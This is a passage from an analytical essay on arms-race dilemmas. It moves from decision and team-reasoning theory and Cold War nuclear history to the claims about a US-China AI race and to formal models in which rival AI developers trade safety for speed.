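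The obvious retort is that two like-minded evidential reasoners end up with 3 each and two causal reasoners with 1 each. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, denies that the poorer players had the choice that the richer ones had, because the million is either already there or not, and the player can't change that. Leslie (1991) is unconvinced. He imagines a perfect double in another half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. He says he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, and that this is as good as real causation for making sure that things get done.

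Leslie's argument is hard to reject when the rival is a perfect double, but few rivals are anything like one. Evidential restraint also lasts only while the rival's choice is unknown. Suppose a reasoner who puts q at 90 per cent has her rival's answer in a sealed envelope. She holds back as long as it stays sealed, but if she opened it she would race whatever the answer was, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0.

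### Regan's cooperators

Regan's button example also shows that the trouble does not come only from selfishness. An act-utilitarian does whatever has the best results, given what others do. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the result is worth 6. Either of them would only make it worse by pushing alone, so both have done what act-utilitarianism requires. Yet the result is 4 points worse than if both had pushed. Each can truthfully say that pushing was pointless because the other wasn't going to push, even though both wanted the same thing.

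Whiff and Poof would also have satisfied act-utilitarianism if they had both pushed. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that well-meaning people who understood the situation would do that. Regan agrees that it is the obvious thing to do, but says that act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

He wanted a theory whose followers, however many or few there were, would always achieve the best result they could as a group, given how everyone else behaved. He proved that no theory can guarantee this if it only specifies which acts to perform, such as pushing or not pushing. Its followers also need the right attitudes and beliefs about one another. In his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person cooperates with whoever else is cooperating. To do this she:

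1. gets ready to play her part in a joint plan;
2. finds out who else is ready;
3. finds out how everyone else will behave;
4. works out the best plan for the cooperators in view of that;
5. does her part in it.

Regan credits the basic idea to the economist Roy Harrod. When people do not generally follow a good practice, Harrod proposed asking whether it would do enough good if only the conscientious followed it. Regan's steps are meant for deciding what to do, unlike Parfit's group principle, which judged people for what they had done together.

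The second step looks circular, because whether Poof is a cooperator depends partly on whether he thinks Whiff is one, which depends on what Whiff thinks of Poof. Regan replies that nobody has to follow this chain to the end. It is enough that each is well-meaning, understands the situation, knows that the other does too, and has no false beliefs further up the chain. But a single false belief can stop them from cooperating. If Poof wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish, he will not push, and Whiff can then do no better than not to push either.

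### Team reasoning

Some economists and philosophers have built the same idea into game theory. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) explain that a team reasoner asks "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should *I* do?", and then does her part in the answer. One of the two puzzles they use to argue for this is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two people each choose "high" or "low". They might get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses high, but standard game theory can't explain why, because high is the best response only for someone who expects the other to choose it. A team reasoner chooses high because it is the best choice for the pair.

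In a prisoner's dilemma, the pair does best if both players cooperate. According to Gold and Sugden, typically between 40 and 50 per cent of people cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money. The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that cooperating can't be rational if the payoffs include everything the players care about, because defecting is then better whatever the other player does. Gold and Sugden reply that he assumes each player decides as an individual.

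Team reasoning differs from altruism. Suppose that two players get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0. If both players are altruists who care only about the average, they value mutual cooperation at 8, mutual defection at 6 and a split at 5. Each should still defect if the other is going to, since 6 is better than 5. Like Whiff and Poof, they can end up with the worse outcome even though each responds correctly to the other, and they need to reason as a pair to be sure of avoiding it.

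Supporters of team reasoning disagree about when people should use it. Michael Bacharach thought it depends on how they see the problem. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A player may see a problem "for us" or a problem "for me", and can't choose which. Someone who sees it as "for us" should allow for the chance that the other player doesn't. In the example just given, she should cooperate only if the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to see it as "for us" too. Bacharach's account does not show that a person who sees the problem as "for me" is making a mistake.

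Robert Sugden adds a condition of reciprocity to team reasoning. A person who reasons this way is ready to do her part, but has no duty to act until she has reason to think the others will do theirs, just as some treaties bind the countries that ratify them only once enough have done so. A history of cooperation can give her that reason, and so can public promises that make each side's choice depend on the other's.

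### When the others are certain to defect

All these views recommend mutual restraint among like-minded people, except causal decision theory in a prisoner's dilemma. Their advice differs more when a person knows the other side will not cooperate. The table uses the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 for the race, and assumes that Whiff wants the best overall result in the button case.

| | Rival certain to race | Poof certain not to push |
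|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | Hold back | Push |
| Superrationality, evidential or causal self-interest | Race | Don't push |
| Regan, and Bacharach's team reasoning | Hold back | Don't push |
| Sugden's team reasoning | Race, unless there is some other reason not to | Don't push |

Universalisation fails this test as a guide to good results, because it leads Whiff to turn a result worth 6 into one worth 0. A follower of Kant might not mind, but someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" out of concern for the consequences should mind. Superrationality and evidential reasoning pass, but only because they stop recommending restraint once a rival's choice is known. At that point, one's own choice is no longer evidence of anything useful, so if someone correctly says that the other side is going to race, neither view gives them a selfish reason to hold back.

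Regan's theory passes the test and may still support restraint. A person with no one to cooperate with does whatever has the best results, as an act-utilitarian would. In the race, the two sides together get 4 if one holds back and 2 if neither does, so she holds back, although she loses a point and knows that her rival is free-riding. With payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the total is 10 if she cooperates alone and 12 if both defect, so she defects. When her rival is certain to defect, then, her decision depends on how much harm she would add by joining in. If a substitute would do the same harm in her place, as with Glover's scientist, Regan's theory gives her no reason to refuse.

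People are seldom certain what others will do. If Whiff is unsure whether Poof will push, the expected value of pushing is 10 multiplied by the chance that Poof pushes, and the expected value of holding back is 6 multiplied by the chance that he doesn't. Whiff should therefore push if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 37.5 per cent. If he underestimates that chance, he may hold back when he should have pushed, and if Poof then pushes, the result is 0 instead of 10.

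## Mistaken beliefs about rivals

A government usually has to guess what weapons an enemy is developing, because the enemy keeps the work secret. If it guesses that the enemy will build a weapon whatever anyone else does, it is relying on the arms-race version of premise (1). That guess can be false, but it can also become true because the government acts on it, if an enemy that would have held back starts building in response.

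The argument that a government should race because its rival will build anyway depends on q₀, the chance that the rival builds if the government abstains. But once the government has started to build, its rival's behaviour is evidence about q₁, the chance that the rival builds if the government does too. The rival's build-up therefore can't show by itself that the rival would have built if the government had abstained.

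### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered the previous December that uranium atoms could be split, and the German army soon put physicists to work on it. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

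Joseph Rotblat at first resolved to tell nobody about the chain reaction, but he gradually changed his mind. In a memoir passage that Miller (2005) reproduces on a blog, he says he convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation with an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. He never envisaged that the Allies would use theirs. His reason for taking part therefore depended entirely on there being a German bomb to deter.

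Germany was never going to have an atomic bomb before the war ended. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build one, and their physicists continued modest research towards a reactor. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

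Rotblat had doubted for some time that his work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, was justified. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned. In another interview, summarised by the online archive Digital Commonwealth, he gave a slightly different reason for leaving, that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. The American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in the journal Science, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

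Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, also explained why others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but none of these reasons depended on Germany, so by 1944 the project could continue without that fear.

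The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, may never have shared Rotblat's reason. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same memoir, Rotblat describes a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when, as he remembered it, Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay for people who want to race for advanced AI, Gwern goes further and says the German rationale had become a propaganda lie by the time rival projects had clearly failed to appear. That is too harsh on most of the scientists, since few of them had seen the intelligence.

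But the American project helped to create a different rival. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on uranium. He wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant the two countries were working on a bomb. Stalin approved a small programme, partly because spies were telling him the same thing. Two weeks after Hiroshima was destroyed in August 1945, he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Its first bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of an American design that spies had passed on.

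Gwern argues that the American bomb immediately made other countries, above all the Soviet Union, want one. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb eventually anyway, so the American project probably affected the timing more than the final result. But nobody in Washington in 1942 could have justified the project as a race against the Soviet Union, because that race had hardly begun.

### The missile gap

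In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles about a year after the first ones became operational, and 500 after two or at most three years. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap".

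Then the Americans began to photograph Soviet territory from satellites. The intelligence estimate of 21 September 1961 put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, though Air Force intelligence dissented and put it at about 50. Historians now usually give the number as four. The Kennedy administration learned within its first year that the gap was in America's favour, but still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

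The New York Review of Books describes a similar false alarm over Soviet missile defences. From the late 1950s until the early 1970s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building a vast system that could shoot down most missiles launched in retaliation for an attack. The article blames a habit of treating worst-case predictions as probable. Planning for the worst case can be prudent, as when people insure their houses against fire. Insurance does not make a fire more likely, however, whereas a rival may well respond to weapons that a government builds as a precaution. *A perilous sense of security*, a critique of American nuclear policy, adds that officials supported worst-case analysis with selective leaks, and that this helped Americans to deny any responsibility for the arms race.

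The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasters had also underestimated Soviet forces. He compared what defence secretaries predicted during the 1960s about Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In 42 of 51 comparisons, the Soviet forces exceeded the top of the predicted range. Wohlstetter therefore rejected the popular theory that the Pentagon drove the arms race by habitually exaggerating the threat. His figures refute the claim that it always exaggerated, but they don't show that the two sides ignored each other. The forecasts may have been too low because they didn't allow for the Soviet response to America's build-up.

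In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) cites Wohlstetter's argument that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he grants that people had some justification for using it, because each superpower saw the other as its main adversary and followed its rival's weapons programmes "almost desperately".

### The perceptual dilemma

A government can count missiles correctly and still be wrong about what its rival wants. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, uses the term "perceptual dilemma" for a race in which both sides misjudge what the other wants. Each side most prefers mutual arms reductions and least prefers disarming while the other arms, but thinks the other would most like to be the only one arming.

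The payoffs used earlier for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma show what follows.

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each side really gets | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| What its rival thinks it gets | 3 | **4** | 0 | 1 |

Each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. But each believes the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever happens, so its own best response is to race. Both sides race and get a payoff of 1 instead of 3, and each can point to the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

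The evidence that the superpowers were in this position comes mostly from surveys. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians. The 1993 study added members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. In both studies, the perceptual dilemma fitted the evidence better than the prisoner's dilemma.

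These measures are indirect. People standing in for the Soviet elite may not have thought as it did, and Australian legislators had no special knowledge of what the Kremlin wanted. In another Australian survey, which also covered business people, soldiers and peace groups, respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma. Senators also had an obvious reason to tell a researcher that they preferred disarmament to superiority. By 1993 Plous himself thought that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that the perceptual dilemma fitted its later years. His work therefore does little to support the view that the whole arms race was a misunderstanding.

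A gesture of restraint works differently in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports an experiment in which people played one game or the other. Players in both games kept competing against a strategy that maintained the status quo, but when they faced a series of disarmament initiatives, those in the perceptual dilemma became significantly more cooperative than those in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs would suggest this result, since an initiative can correct a rival's mistaken belief, but a rival that prefers to arm while the other side disarms will take advantage of it. Plous recommends initiatives that are clear and limited in time. The time limit also limits the loss if the rival does take advantage.

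### How a small doubt spreads

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither is badly mistaken about the other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a small doubt about the other country can be enough to cause a race, even when that doubt is perfectly accurate.

In the model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs a country c, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and only the country itself knows its own c. A country that builds alone gains μ from being ahead. A country that holds back while its rival builds loses d, which is larger than any possible c, so every country would rather build than face an armed rival unarmed. Countries whose cost is below μ build whatever the rival does, but the others would hold back if they were sure that the rival would too.

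Let p be the chance that the rival builds. Building yields (1 − p)μ − c on average, and holding back yields −pd, so a country builds if:

c < (1 − p)μ + pd

Suppose that μ is 0.4, that d is 10, and that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 5 per cent of countries have a cost below 0.4 and so always build. Now the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each country knows that its rival has at least a 5 per cent chance of building. Building is then the better choice for any country with a cost below 0.88, which is 11 per cent of them.
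2. Each country can work this out, so it puts the chance that its rival builds at 11 per cent or more. That makes building better for costs up to 1.46, or 18 per cent of countries.
3. Further rounds raise the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and the next round brings in everybody.

Nineteen in twenty countries would hold back if they were sure their rival would too, yet all of them build. They build because they expect their rival to, and that expectation is correct only because the rival expects the same of them.

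The spread can also stop early if low costs are rarer within the same range. For example, if the share of countries with a cost below c is (c/8)², only a quarter have a cost below 4, instead of half. If μ is 1.8, about 5 per cent of countries still always build, but the spread stops at around 12 per cent because countries with high costs can see that a rival is unlikely to build. Mutual building is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

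Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for a complete spread the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of countries with a cost of c or less, F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible cost. In the first example F(c) × d is 1.25c, so the condition holds. It fails when each side knows the other's costs fairly precisely. The spread also requires distrust on both sides. If everyone knows that one country's preferences are peaceful, its rival has little to fear, and the chain of reasoning never starts.

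### When talk can stop it

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium of this model in which free messages carry information. This is surprising because every country wants its rival to hold back, whatever it means to do itself, and so would seem to have a reason to send the same peaceful message. The equilibrium divides countries into three groups by their cost of building. The "very tough" countries have the lowest costs and include all those that always build. They say "dove" but intend to build. "Fairly tough" countries say "hawk". The rest, called "normal", say "dove" and mean it.

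| Messages | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Both say "dove" | Normal countries hold back, and very tough ones build |
| Both say "hawk" | Neither builds |
| One says each | Both build |

Surprisingly, if both countries say "hawk", neither builds. Only fairly tough countries say "hawk", so each learns that the other is not one that always builds. A fairly tough country accepts more races in return for always knowing what its rival will do, which it wouldn't know if it said "dove", because a rival that also says "dove" may be one that always builds. A normal country would lose by saying "hawk", because it would get into more races that it doesn't want. And because fairly tough countries say "hawk", a normal country that hears "dove" faces a small enough risk to hold back. If countries that always build are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero.

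This is only one possible equilibrium. In another, nobody believes the messages and everyone builds. Talk also doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side knows the other will build regardless. Even when talk works, an honest dove sometimes suffers the full loss d. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Hitler signed it without intending to keep to it. Their other examples include the 1963 test ban treaty, where both sides may have been sincere, and Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the types in the model but do not test it.

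Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence failures, thought that the theory of arms races had helped Hitler. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* quotes her on the British in the 1930s, who could not understand why France was reluctant to disarm. They believed that an arms race had caused the First World War and that every French reduction therefore made peace more secure. Hitler told them what they wanted to hear, though his behaviour contradicted it. Acting on a prediction that a rival will hold back can thus make the prediction false, just as acting on a prediction that the rival will race can make it true.

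### Is China racing?

American politicians of both parties treat it as an established fact that China is racing to build advanced AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects other examples. Vice President JD Vance worried that if Americans paused for safety, they might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite pursue its makers' goals. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. When the heads of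 several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

Such statements are better evidence of American intentions than of Chinese ones. The best evidence that China will press on comes from its companies. DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, only four months after OpenAI released its first model of that kind. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, says DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

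Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they accept that it could still start to race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and conduct do not suggest that it has this goal. They quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. As evidence on the other side, they cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

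Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, as the Allies found with Germany. But secrecy can leave traces. Flerov inferred that there was an American bomb project from what physicists had stopped publishing. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published its models for anyone to download. A Chinese government project hidden from the country's own companies would be harder to rule out.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because a country can compete hard in AI without racing to superintelligence. The distillation campaigns, in particular, are weak evidence of what China would do if America slowed down. A developer that trains on the answers of a rival's models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Arbel and Tokson argue that American advances speed up Chinese ones. OpenAI kept its methods for reasoning models quiet, for example, but the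 release showed competitors that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts to it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model only four months later, however, so it may already have been working on the idea. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. They think AI is different because its advances spread through research papers, public access to models and the hiring of rivals' staff.

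Some of the American evidence comes from groups with an interest in the conclusion, as it did during the missile gap. In September 1961, the highest estimate of Soviet missiles came from the service that would operate America's own. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a Chinese race comes from technology companies, which have privileged information but also stand to gain from light regulation. That is a reason to check their claims, not to assume they are false. The American government also doesn't always act as its speeches suggest. It has loosened its export controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese analyst who judged by the speeches alone might overestimate how single-mindedly the United States is racing.

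TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for slowing down in an essay that also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. He did not say whether China would race or hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, peaceful countries and the most aggressive ones both send the conciliatory message, so words like Guo's could come from either. Trump's reply sounded more hawkish, and in their model, when one country sends a hawkish message and the other a conciliatory one, both build weapons.

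Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may start one, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and invites a response. Rendall and colleagues also fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American view that there is a race becomes widely accepted. This is plausible, but Arbel and Tokson cite no Chinese decision caused by American talk of a race. The Soviet response to Hiroshima is firmer evidence that one side's project can start another's, though Stalin was responding to the bomb itself rather than to talk of a race.

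### Rival companies

Companies say the same about one another, but they have more evidence than governments do because they can test each other's products and hire each other's researchers. They are therefore less likely to be as wrong about a competitor's abilities as American intelligence was about Soviet missiles, though a competitor's intentions are harder to determine.

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, both seemed to agree with Amodei that development should slow down. If all three meant it, any of them who assumed that the others intended to race would be mistaken, as in a perceptual dilemma. But a company that did intend to race would also gain by persuading the others to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join them. In August he had written in favour of accelerating American innovation and slowing the country's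 rivals.

Public agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a rival company won't press on regardless. Competitors learn more from a step that would hurt a company that planned to race, or expose it if it did. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems could be such a step if the evaluators are free to report what they find.

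## Mathematical models of an AI race

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could show rivals that the company is not racing, but could also show them how close behind they are. Whether this makes a race safer depends on how the rivals would respond, which researchers have tried to work out with mathematical models. They use the models to derive what developers would do if they weighed danger against advantage in a particular way, not to estimate how dangerous AI is, so it matters which assumption produces each result.

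### Teams that trade safety for speed

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

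A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number μ sets how much ability matters. If μ is large, one team is usually so far ahead that its rivals gain little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

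- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This costs the team something only if it wins, so it loses ε/n.

Each team goes on cutting until the gain equals the loss, which gives:

s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ is at least en

With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Because all the teams cut safety equally, each still has a one in five chance of winning. But each team's expected payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.2 if they had all been completely safe.

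More teams make this worse because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but gains as much as before by cutting corners. If one of the five teams withdraws, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If a newcomer takes its place, the chance stays at 60 per cent. The model treats the number of teams as fixed, so it can't predict whether a newcomer is likely to replace a team that withdraws. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which splitting an industry among more firms likewise shifts its resources towards speed.

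Knowledge can also raise the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. When everybody's capability is public, the danger depends on the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own to just below s − Δ. The runner-up then gets about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader must keep its own safety level no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

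For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0 | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

These patterns have exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, disaster is more likely if capabilities are private (56 per cent) than if they are public (42 per cent). Extra teams can also make a race safer if capabilities are private and ability matters a lot. With μ = 10 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent for two teams to 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

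The model's results depend most on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety decides a race between two well-matched teams. Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to a rival's carelessness or reward its restraint.

### Two states that race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give each competitor only two options. They ask whether a state could serve its own interests by accepting a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

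- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the frontrunner's lead.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI. Both states get −C if that happens, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about the outcome. The larger it is, the more luck decides who wins.

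A state's AI is completely safe if it wins after pausing, but a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). When σ = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, which raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

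The table gives the payoffs to evenly matched states when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| A state's payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Preemption" for any situation in which the only stable outcome is for both states to race. At C = 3 the game is a stag hunt, which they call "Trust". A state should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48 per cent likely to pause. At C = 10 each state does better to pause even if its rival races. They call this "Safe Harmony", and its only stable outcome is for both states to pause.

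To find where one situation gives way to another, let Q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × Q − 1

For evenly matched states, Q is 0.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers both thresholds.

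The fourth situation, "Subversion", occurs only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2, which gives the frontrunner an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states do the same. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. At C = 2, the frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races too, so it should pause even though it knows its rival won't. Its restraint also lowers the chance of disaster from 15 per cent if both race to about 6 per cent, because the careful state will probably still win.

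Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5 per cent. But in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on a comparable scale, and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. These forecasts cover the overall risk from advanced AI, whereas the model's figure should be the *extra* risk a state takes by racing instead of pausing.

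The risk a state accepts also determines how much speed it gains. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk, the thresholds for evenly matched states would move from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.6 and 21. A mutual pause would be easier to sustain, but it would be much harder for one state to justify leaving a mutual race, because a rival that raced alone would be almost certain to win.

When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no penalty for delay, which is not what most people would mean by a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the states always wins. The model is therefore a better argument for building superintelligence carefully than for not building it.

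They also say their model improves on Armstrong's by letting the cost of disaster exceed the value of winning, but this difference is smaller than it seems. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C turns a safe win into 1, a disaster into 0 and a rival's safe win into 1 − W/(1 + C). Armstrong's enmity therefore equals W/(1 + C), and a very high C is equivalent to low enmity. The new situations come mainly from limiting each state to two levels of safety, so it can't respond to a rival by being only slightly less careful.

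Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. These are evidence of wider concern, but not evidence that any government puts C above 1.6. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

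### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other do so. Safety research advances as well, so a level of capability that is dangerous now may be safe later. The model uses these symbols:

- a₁ and a₂ are the firms' speeds, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
- A₁ and A₂ are their capabilities. A firm at full speed adds 1 unit a year.
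- X is the safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe. It rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1.
- D is the distance of the more capable firm above X.
- λ is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while D is above zero. At λ = 0.05, the chance of disaster is about 5 per cent a year. At or below the threshold there is no danger.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.
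- r is the discount rate, the rate at which a firm marks down future profits.

The first firm's yearly profit is exp(αA₁ − βA₂), and the second's is exp(αA₂ − βA₁). A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can rise with D in the full model, but a constant hazard is enough to show how the model works.

Suppose that both firms start exactly on the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g and stay on it. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the firms are above the threshold from then on and face the hazard λ. A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r + λ − k) in total, so:

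- pacing is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing is worth R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

With α − β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, times a year's profit at the present rate. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) times that profit. The two are equal at λ = 0.05, so both firms prefer pacing at any higher hazard.

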